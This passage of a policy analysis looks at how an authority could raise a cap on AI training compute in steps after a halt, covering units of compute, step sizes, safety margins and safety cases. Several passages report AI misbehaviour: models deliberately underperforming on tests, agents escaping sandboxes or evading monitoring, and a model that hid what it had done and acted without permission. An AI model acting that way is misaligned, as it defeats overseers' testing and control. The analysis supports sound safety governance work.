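| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 | A revision procedure; lifting the restrictions requires long success in alignment research and scientific consensus | No |
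| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | A compute threshold for oversight, not a cap | Safety institutes may pause projects, based on audits | No |
| Amodei | Capability thresholds without values | A qualified agency, on evidence of better safety and security | No |
| OpenAI | A capability limit relative to people, without a value | AI companies by agreement, on evidence of adequate safeguards | No |

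Most parts of a stepwise schedule have already been proposed. An authority could take its starting cap from one of the treaties, its audits from Scholefield and colleagues, and its waiting period, which an agency could extend, from Amodei. But nobody appears to have combined a numerical starting cap with a stated step size and a test for each increase. The plans with figures in FLOP are mainly designed to hold development back, which left little reason to work out the increases in detail. The plans with successive thresholds come from companies that want development to continue and whose leaders have not committed to a number at which it would stop.

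The parts are also harder to combine than the table might suggest, because they limit different things. Scher and colleagues count FLOP because inspectors can check a run's size before it starts. Amodei wants limits on what models can do, as do Altman and Brockman. Capabilities matter more for safety but are harder to establish in advance. An authority that started with a treaty's cap and then used the companies' thresholds would need a way to convert one into the other, and none exists yet. The choice of unit also affects what a 2x or 10x step would mean.

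## Should steps be measured in raw compute, effective compute or capability?

A "10x step" could mean ten times as many FLOP in a training run, ten times as much effective compute, or some agreed increase in what the model can do. These differ whenever training methods improve, and methods will improve during any halt that lets research continue. The choice of unit therefore determines how large the first step is.

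### Counting raw compute

Raw compute is the plain number of FLOP. For pre-training, you can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two FLOP per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

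6 x 70 billion x 15 trillion = 6.3x10^24 FLOP

This run would break a cap of 10^24 FLOP but stay below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so an authority can refuse an oversized run before it begins. Heim and Koessler point out that developers already have good reason to estimate their compute accurately in advance, because large runs cost so much.

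The drawback of raw compute is that the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year.

### Estimating effective compute

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying raw compute by an efficiency factor, which is how many times as much FLOP an older reference method would need for the same result. If a new method needs a third of the FLOP, the factor is 3, and a run of 10^27 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 3x10^27 FLOP.

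Developers don't retrain their best models with old methods to find this factor, so researchers have to infer it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that newer models perform as if N and D were larger than they really are, by an amount that grows steadily over time. They then looked for the growth rate that best fitted the recorded losses. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months,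 or roughly 6x down to 1.8x a year.

That estimate covers only pre-training, and the data end before the first reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on capability tests instead of loss. They estimated how much compute alone raises a score by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares a training method but its models differ in size. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better methods and data. Their central estimate was about 6x a year, but the range was 1x to 50x, largely because the three families produced such different results.

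MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures still. It takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that compute efficiency rose 16x a year, and a weighted average implied about 60x.

These last figures describe catching up with a level that someone has already reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This saves a great deal of compute but helps much less with surpassing the larger model. The catch-up figures are therefore most relevant to a restart from a low cap, such as 10^24 FLOP, where developers would be working back up to the level of larger models still in use. If the cap is at the frontier, the lower estimates are probably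 a better guide.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next. Prices offer a partial check, since the available figures cover running models rather than training them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better methods alone have lowered the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test by about 3.2x a year.

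The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts efficiency growth at 2x to 6x a year. With raw compute growing 5x a year, effective compute at the frontier would have been growing 10x to 30x a year.

### What an 18-month halt does to the first step

Suppose a halt freezes the cap on training compute at 10^27 FLOP for 18 months while research on training methods continues. Methods would improve by 3^1.5, or about 5.2x, over the halt if they improve 3x a year, and by 14.7x if they improve 6x a year. A model trained at the cap on the last day would therefore have 5 to 15 times the effective compute of one trained at the cap on the first day. If the authority then raised the cap 10x, new models could have 52 to 147 times the effective compute of those from before the halt.

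An authority that wanted an effective step of only 4x would have to restart training with a lower raw cap. Dividing 4 by 5.2 gives 0.77, so the cap would fall to 7.7x10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over 18 months | Effective size of a 10x raw step | Raw cap for a 4x effective step, as a share of the old cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.8x | 28x | 1.41 |
| 3x | 5.2x | 52x | 0.77 |
| 6x | 14.7x | 147x | 0.27 |
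| 10x | 32x | 316x | 0.13 |

Measuring the step against a model trained before the halt would have the odd effect of forbidding runs that were legal the day before the restart. The authority could avoid this by first having a developer train a new model at the old cap with the latest methods and having testers examine it. A 4x increase in the raw compute cap soon afterwards would then be close to a 4x effective step from a model the testers had already examined. But the new model would itself have 5 to 15 times its predecessor's effective compute, and a schedule written purely in FLOP would not require anyone to test it, so the authority would have to add that requirement.

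### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

The example also assumes that methods improve as fast during a halt as before it, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared older and newer designs and added or removed individual innovations. Switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data.

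Both changes help more in larger runs. In figures that Epoch AI takes from the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3x10^16. Scaling a transformer run between those sizes, a 30x increase in raw compute, therefore increased effective compute by about 124x with the LSTM as the reference, but by 30x with the transformer as the reference. Officials acting in good faith could choose different reference methods and get very different sizes for the same step.

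Not every innovation works this way. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's benefit at 10x to 50x in large runs, while multi-query attention, another well-known change to model design, made no difference to training efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. Capability would then stop rising soon after compute did, and the estimate of a 5x to 15x gain at the old cap would be too high. But researchers could still develop methods during the halt that did little at 10^27 FLOP and a great deal at 10^28. Testers would see almost no progress for 18 months, and then the first step in raw compute would combine the gains from the larger run with those from the stored-up methods.

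It is unclear how close the world is to that extreme. The experiments used training runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models extrapolate the results by five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

Companies' methods also differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary. A single official factor for the whole industry would therefore understate the effective compute of the company with the best methods, which is the one the authority most needs to watch. If each company supplied its own factor instead, the authority would have to trust the company or inspect its trade secrets.

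Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, partly because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance it should refer to. They think it works better inside companies, some of which have used it to decide when to retest a model, with thresholds ranging from a 2x to a 6x increase. This seems right for a restart too. An authority needs a rough estimate of effective compute to understand how large a step it is proposing, but such estimates are far too uncertain to use in deciding whether a company has broken the law.

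### What counts towards the total?

Raw compute is easier to measure, but the authority still has to decide which FLOP to include. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training for three reasons: the later stages were small when they wrote, scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, and developers and their customers fine-tune a model so often that recounting each version would be a heavy burden. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data.) They accept that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. To allow for this, they would leave a margin of roughly a factor of ten when setting the threshold, rather than count the extra FLOP.

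By contrast, Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act includes computation for synthetic data (data that a model produces) and for fine-tuning. Aguirre's count is broader still, as it follows the data back through earlier models, although Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* exclude discarded trial models.

| Computation | Pre-training only | Recital 111 | Aguirre's full accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
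| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Producing synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the larger model that produced the data | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Trial models that people discard | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Computation at use | No | No | Separate limit on speed |

A narrow count can leave out a lot of the compute used in reinforcement learning. In this stage a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Writing the attempts takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and the formula with the six leaves this out entirely. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts, the writing alone would take 1.4x10^24 FLOP, more than a fifth of its pre-training compute.

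The two ways of counting compute differ more when a model is trained by distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. If training BERT took 100 units, counting only DistilBERT's own training gives 3, while Aguirre's count adds BERT's training and gives 103. Officials can include that earlier compute only if they can trace where the training data came from, sometimes through several models.

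A reasoning model can also improve its answers without further training, by computing for longer when someone uses it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that the European threshold may miss these gains unless regulators interpret the word "cumulative" very broadly. Aguirre proposes a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, about the top speed of 320,000 A100 chips. That would stop a developer from running a model extremely fast, but not from letting a slower one work on a problem for a week.

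Under a binding cap, companies would move even more of their computation into whatever the authority didn't count, so the authority should count synthetic data production as well as every stage of training. It could set separate rules for older, larger models. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep using models from before the halt, even those far above its cap of 10^24 FLOP, but limits any post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Owners could continue to adapt an old model but could not use a frontier-scale amount of compute to improve it.

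The authority must use whichever rule it picks at every step. If it switched from the narrow count to the broad one between steps, the largest permitted run could shrink even if the cap stayed at the same number.

### Measuring capability directly

A capability index avoids these accounting problems by measuring what the model can do. Ho and colleagues built theirs from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and chose the values that best fitted:

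score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and α controls how quickly scores on a test rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the tests given to different models overlap, the method can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if no single test has been given to both. Epoch AI uses a rescaled and regularly updated version as its Epoch Capabilities Index.

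GPT-5 is a good test of the three units. It used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was probably a step down in raw compute. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's, which would put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the index, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, and that difference is about as large as the best models' usual gain in a year.

Ho and colleagues' figures also allow a rough conversion into effective compute. In their Llama data, the index rises by 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The difference of 0.56 between the two models would correspond to 28 times as much effective compute, or 16 to 106 times depending on which Llama family is used. Some of the gain came from inference compute, since the score is for GPT-5's high-effort reasoning setting. Still, if a cap on raw compute had been set at GPT-4.5's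 level, OpenAI could have trained and released GPT-5 without passing a gate.

An authority can use the same figures to roughly compare compute with capability. With unchanged methods, a 10x raw step would add about 0.39 to the index. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 a year at fixed compute, or 0.45 over 18 months. So during an 18-month halt that did not restrict research, capability at the old cap could rise slightly more than it would from a 10x raw step with the old methods. This comparison is very uncertain because their range for the yearly gain is 0.1 to 0.5.

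A capability index tracks danger more closely than a count of FLOP does, but still only roughly, because a single number hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding test than the index predicted and worse on one that involved images, while several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computer networks with only a small change in its overall score.

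Companies could also dispute the scores, which depend on the wording of the questions, the software around the model, how long the model is allowed to reason and which tests are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. These flaws are tolerable in a research tool, but they would become serious if permission to start a training run worth billions of dollars depended on a fraction of a point.

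The company might also try to get a low score. Heim and Koessler warn that developers can pick convenient tests, and that a model may deliberately underperform. When testers don't find an ability, it is also hard to prove that the model lacks it, because they may have failed to bring it out. A developer can't cheat on raw compute in this way, because using fewer FLOP actually produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

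The most important objection is still timing, since an authority can measure capability only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist.

### A raw cap with capability triggers

Each unit is useful for a different part of the decision, so the most sensible design combines them. The authority sets the cap in raw FLOP, then uses test results to decide whether it may rise. Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach to ordinary regulation is similar.

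In a restart, the authority would also need to watch for efficiency gains between gates. Suppose the last model tested at 10^27 FLOP scored 3.0 on the index. With unchanged methods, a model at 10^28 should score about 3.4. If it scored 3.8, that would suggest methods had become roughly ten times as efficient. Nobody would have broken the compute limit, but the step would have been much larger than planned. Further increases should then pause while testers find out why.

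A second trigger should depend on specific dangerous abilities, whatever the model's overall score, because of the specialisation problem. Both triggers should also apply to models well below the cap, or another model like GPT-5 would go untested. The rules could require developers to notify the authority whenever they expect a model to beat the best one tested so far.

Triggers based on the index would sometimes give false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed and found that their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. With error rates like that, an alarm would justify a closer look but not an automatic cut in the cap.

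If the alarm proved correct, the authority could lower the raw cap to compensate. Keep the Future Human would give an international agency that power. MIRI's draft agreement would instead control methods, allowing a monitored run to use only those that existed before the agreement took effect. A restart could adapt this by having each gate approve either more compute or a set of new methods, but not both. Testers would then know whether compute or methods had caused any jump in capability. However, inspectors would have to examine companies' most valuable secrets and decide when a small improvement counted as a new method.

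Lowering the cap works only while a dangerous model needs a cluster that inspectors can find. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, or in just under four years at 6x. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that compute limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could do it. A schedule that keeps its cap low for many years would therefore also have to slow research on training methods.

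## How large should each step be?

An authority that sets the cap in raw FLOP still has to choose a multiple for each increase. Every step needs its own gate, so the running example's rise from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP could take anywhere from three gates to ten, depending on the multiple. Smaller steps take longer overall, but they keep each new model closer to one that testers have already examined.

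The table assumes that a full cycle of training, testing, waiting and approval takes a year. It also assumes that developers split extra compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so a 10x step makes the model about 3.2 times as large. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' capability index to convert each step into months of recent frontier progress, with training methods unchanged.

| Step | Gates from 10^27 to 10^30 | Years | Growth in model size per step | Equivalent progress per step |
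|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3 | 3 | 3.2x | 8 months |
| 4x | 5 | 5 | 2x | 5 months |
| 2x | 10 | 10 | 1.4x | 2.5 months |

Very small steps have drawbacks besides the delay. A 2x step raises the index by only about 0.12, and a difference that small could come from how testers set up the model, so they would learn little at each gate about whether their forecasts work. Training methods also keep improving between gates. If they improve 3x a year and gates are a year apart, they add more than the doubling does, and an even smaller step would barely reduce the total change.

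### The companies' intervals of 2x, 4x and 6x

The nearest existing practice comes from AI companies' own safety policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. Three early policies required new tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. The multiple set the interval between tests and did not cap compute, so a company could keep training unless a test gave a worrying result.

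In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed to design warning tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a serious concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could then gain 4x in effective compute before the next test and still be 1.5x short of that level. Anthropic made this 6x buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could safely continue during testing. It added that more dangerous models might need tests at every 2x increase, or a larger buffer.

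OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest interval between tests, calling for them whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had the longest, with tests for every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind wanted warning tests that a model would trigger before it came within 6x of a dangerous level. Because this buffer was the same size as the interval, a model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could reach the dangerous level just as the next tests were due.

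Effective compute at the frontier has recently grown 10x to 30x a year. At that pace, a 2x rule would require tests about every three months, a 4x rule every five to seven months, and a 6x rule every six to nine months.

Later versions moved away from these intervals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing mainly to releases. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major new agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Its rules on when to test no longer mention a 2x increase, but five months later Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, still gave 2x as OpenAI's interval and called it the most conservative of the three.

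Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. After each round of post-training on later versions, staff check whether the model's capabilities have changed enough to require another assessment. They may test more often if progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer looks adequate. The section on assessment contains no 6x rule.

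Anthropic kept its multiple for longer. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which discusses the October 2024 version, the company would do a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than 4x since the last one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) is built around regular Risk Reports and has no separate section for the evaluation protocol, which originally contained the 4x rule. Version 3.4, from July, has the same structure.

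OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests one reason for the shift. Advances in reasoning had let the company develop new capabilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often. A test tied to compute can come too late for a model that improves this way. But dangers can arise during training or internal use, before any test tied to release. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list.

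In August 2026 OpenAI returned to something like a stepped approach, delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence that its safeguards worked. It did not say how much larger the delayed run would be.

The companies' experience therefore provides only modest support for steps of 2x to 6x. They seem to have chosen these numbers by judgement rather than calculation, and they applied them to effective compute. If better methods make training 3x more efficient between two gates, a 4x step in effective compute allows only a 1.3x increase in raw compute.

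### An upper limit on the step

An authority can calculate a limit for itself from the safety margin, the estimated distance between the model just tested and the level at which a model would be unacceptably dangerous. Suppose testers put the margin at 12x in effective compute. The next model will differ from the tested one for three reasons: it will use more raw compute, its developer will have better training methods, and people will find ways to get more out of it after its own tests. If these gains multiply, their product has to stay within the margin:

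step × gain from methods × gain from later enhancement ≤ safety margin

Dividing gives the largest safe step:

step ≤ safety margin / (gain from methods × gain from later enhancement)

With a margin of 12, a gain from methods of 1.5 and a gain from enhancement of 2, the limit is 12 / (1.5 × 2) = 4x. If the gain from enhancement could be 5, the limit falls to 1.6x, which rules out even a doubling.

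The next table turns the calculation round and gives the margin that each step would need, again with a gain of 1.5 from methods.

| Step | Enhancement of 2x | Enhancement of 5x | Enhancement of 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| 4x | 12 | 30 | 120 |
| 10x | 30 | 75 | 300 |

The gain from enhancement matters most, and it is hard to estimate. Enhancement includes better prompts, extra fine-tuning, and software that lets a model use tools or check its own work. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and converted each one into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to an increase of more than 5x, and some to more than 20x. Heim and Koessler (2024) give a similar range of 5x to 20x.

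Both estimates are now dated. Developers build many of those techniques into their models before release, which leaves less for others to add, but people may have found new techniques that add more. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation (trying to bring out everything a model can do) as a lower bound on what the model could do in use.

The calculation should include only gains that the testers have missed. If they test a model with the best available tools and let it reason for as long as a determined user would, less remains for others to discover, so better elicitation can justify a larger step. In the example, reducing the possible later gain from 5x to 2x raises the limit from 1.6x to 4x. However, the same work might also show that the margin is smaller than testers thought.

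The limit also suggests that the early company rules left little margin. Anthropic's 4x testing interval and 6x buffer left a factor of 1.5 for later enhancement, far less than the 5x that Davidson and colleagues give as typical. The company also tested every three months, which would have caught some of these gains, but only after they appeared.

The gain from methods depends on the time between gates. Methods that improve 3x a year gain 1.5x in about four and a half months. If the next gate were a year away, the gain would be 3x and the largest step in the first example would fall from 4x to 2x. A longer wait gives testers more time to find problems, but the next model will differ more from the last. Testing a new model at the old cap shortly before the step, as after a halt, would avoid this larger difference.

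Each step also uses up part of the margin. Suppose the authority allows the 4x step and methods improve by 1.5x as expected. The new model has six times the effective compute of the old one, so a margin of 12 shrinks to 2. At the next gate the formula gives 2 / (1.5 × 2), or about 0.67, so the authority would have to lower the cap by a third.

Another 4x step would be possible only if people had meanwhile made more capable models tolerable, for example through better security or stronger defences against cyberattacks. These improvements would have to raise the margin sixfold, back to 12, before each further step. Without them, five steps of 4x would need a starting margin of more than 15,000, which nobody could credibly estimate. The thousandfold rise therefore depends on progress in safety between gates, whatever step size the authority chooses.

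This is also a reason to make the steps smaller as the margin shrinks. If the halt began at 10^24 FLOP, the authority could use 10x steps up to 10^27, because people already have experience with models across most of that range. Beyond the largest familiar models, a 10x step would need a margin of at least 30 even under the table's most favourable assumption, so 2x or 4x is easier to defend.

The formula gives an upper limit, not a target. Its inputs are rough estimates, and how testers would establish the margin is a large, separate question. The formula also assumes that danger rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. A sudden change in a model's motives or a sudden new ability would break that assumption.

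### Can testers predict the next model?

Scaling laws let researchers predict a larger model's loss quite well, but a gate has to establish what the model can do.

Performance on tasks is less regular. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require frontier developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2-XL, from 2019, scored 32.4%, and by 2024 the best models had reached about 90%. This rise would have been hard to predict from the early scores alone. The proposal describes some abilities as "emergent", meaning they appear in unpredictable jumps as models improve.

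Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real, because the way a test is scored can create them. If a model must get all ten parts of a task right to pass, and it gets each part right 80% of the time, it passes about 11% of the time. At 90% per part it passes 35% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90%. The pass rate shoots up even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. Testers who recorded the score for each part would have seen the improvement coming.

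So testers at a gate should give partial credit wherever they can, because it improves forecasts. But the danger can still rise abruptly when the underlying skill improves gradually. A model that can complete only nine of the ten stages of a cyberattack fails to break into the network, but it succeeds once it can complete the tenth.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, shows how fast scores can rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. Testers who relied on this test at a gate in March would have seen almost no ability to solve the puzzles, less than six months before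 a model could solve most of them.

These results show that a score near zero is poor evidence of a large safety margin. They do not show how much a 2x or 10x step adds, because the models came from different companies, which have not disclosed their training compute, and better methods may account for much of the gain. The foundation also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, and the score rose to 99.9%. The model was the same, so the enhancement term in the formula has to cover gains like this.

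### Testing during a training run

If forecasts are this uncertain, testers could examine the model during training. Developers routinely save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints. In a run of 10^28 FLOP, testers could examine checkpoints saved at 2x10^27, 4x10^27 and 8x10^27 FLOP. The authority might then allow a 10x step but require the developer to stop if a checkpoint did much better than forecast.

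*Certified Safe* would require a developer to give the regulator, before training, a timeline and estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. Comparing those estimates with the capabilities measured at each checkpoint would show how predictable the run was. Anthropic's first policy also provided for forecasts before each run, but only to inform the company's leaders. In a restart, the authority could make such forecasts binding.

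However, a checkpoint differs from a finished model trained with the same compute. A tenth of the way through training, the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has used 6.3x10^23 FLOP and seen 1.5 trillion tokens. A developer who planned to use only that much compute, with the same balance between size and data, would train a model with about 22 billion parameters on 4.7 trillion tokens. The checkpoint has seen too little data for its size. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which improves it, and an interrupted run has not reached that stage.

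The checkpoint also has not had the slow or expensive fine-tuning that comes later, and Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that this might make a model seem less capable. The company promised to do some fine-tuning before these tests, and thought it might have to do all of it at higher levels of danger. Without it, a checkpoint will tend to look safer than it is, and underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it.

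Testers can get a fairer picture by copying the checkpoint and finishing the copy as if the run were ending there, with the final adjustments and full post-training. Pausing the main run for two weeks at each of the three points to do this would make a three-month run almost 50% longer and leave very expensive chips idle. Letting the run continue during the tests avoids this delay but uses up some of the safety margin.

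Alternatively, the developer could first train complete smaller models, using the methods it plans to use for the large one. Runs at a hundredth and a tenth of the final size would add about 11% to the compute used. They would show how much the new methods improved results before the large run began, although they could miss the effect of a method that helps only at the largest scale. The developer could use both the smaller runs and the checkpoints, since the smaller runs would improve the forecasts against which testers judge the checkpoints.

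Checkpoints spaced by FLOP work best during pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may gain a dangerous skill with a small share of the total compute, so the last checkpoint, at 8x10^27 FLOP, could come before the most important change. Testers would need to examine the model several times during reinforcement learning and again at the end, even if total compute had barely increased.

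## What must be shown before the next step is allowed?

At each gate, the developer can test only models that already exist, but the authority has to decide whether to allow a larger one that nobody has trained yet. If a developer has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and the authority is considering a 4x step, they have to predict whether a model trained with 4x10^27 FLOP would be safe. The developer therefore has to provide test results for the current model, a forecast for the next one, and reasons to believe the forecast.

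Such material usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the 4x step, one objective might be that no model trained under the new cap could help an amateur break into a power company's network. The evidence would include test results at 10^27, and the arguments would link those results to larger models. The scope would state which sizes, training methods and uses the case covers.

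*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Making these arguments is the hard part, because AI developers cannot predict most of a model's behaviour from its design before they train it, whereas engineers can do this for an aircraft.

### Kinds of evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four categories: the system is unable to cause one, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last argument is of little use early in a restart because the advisers would need their own safety case. An authority would also want evidence that nobody can steal the model and that the developer's earlier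 forecasts were accurate.

| Evidence | What testers check now | What remains uncertain about the next model |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Whether the model can do a dangerous task with the best available tools | Whether more compute adds the ability |
| Safeguards hold | Whether monitors catch the model and barriers contain it | Whether they would hold against a stronger model |
| Acceptable behaviour | Whether the model lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions | Whether its behaviour changes as its abilities grow |
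| Secure weights | Whether attackers could copy the model | Whether better-funded attackers will try |
| Accurate forecasts | Whether the model performed as the developer predicted | Whether the same forecasting method works at the next size |

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers usually start with exam questions and simulated tasks. These are quick, but they don't show whether the model would help a person do something they couldn't do without it. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised biology trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

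This is strong evidence because the trial measured what people achieved in a laboratory. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, AI help could, by a rough calculation, have nearly tripled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues also ran the trial in mid-2025 but didn't publish it until February 2026. By then, developers had released stronger models. A gated restart would make such trials more useful, since the tested model could still be among the largest permitted when the results came in.

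Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must show that safeguards contain it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Testers can check safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI did this before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. In a separate pilot review, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds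 of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An authority should have an outsider repeat the attack before it counts a repair as evidence.

Monitoring also has to be fast enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Testers could stage violations and time the response. But a more capable model could do more damage in the same hour, so a response time that was adequate at 10^27 FLOP might be too slow after the next compute increase.

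Evidence about behaviour comes largely from tests that give a model the chance to lie, cheat or go beyond its instructions. A good result for one model may not hold for the next, even within a product line. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on such tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and would continue with a task without asking permission.

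Tests can also miss problems that appear in ordinary work, which is one reason to observe a model in use before the next gate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had gone through the company's pre-release tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

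Outside assessors can draw on several sources of evidence. Apollo Research, one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, studies whether models work covertly against their developers, which it calls subversion. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about training is especially useful at a gate because assessors can check it against training records, which a model can't change by behaving well when watched.

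The rest of the case depends on security, because anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator certify data centres by the resources of the attackers they can withstand, with similar requirements for employees' credentials and for any code that interacts with the model. A developer can complete this part of the case before the next model exists, since it concerns buildings, staff and software. But the security must be strong enough for the next model, which will be a more tempting target than the current one.

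### Tying approval to forecasts

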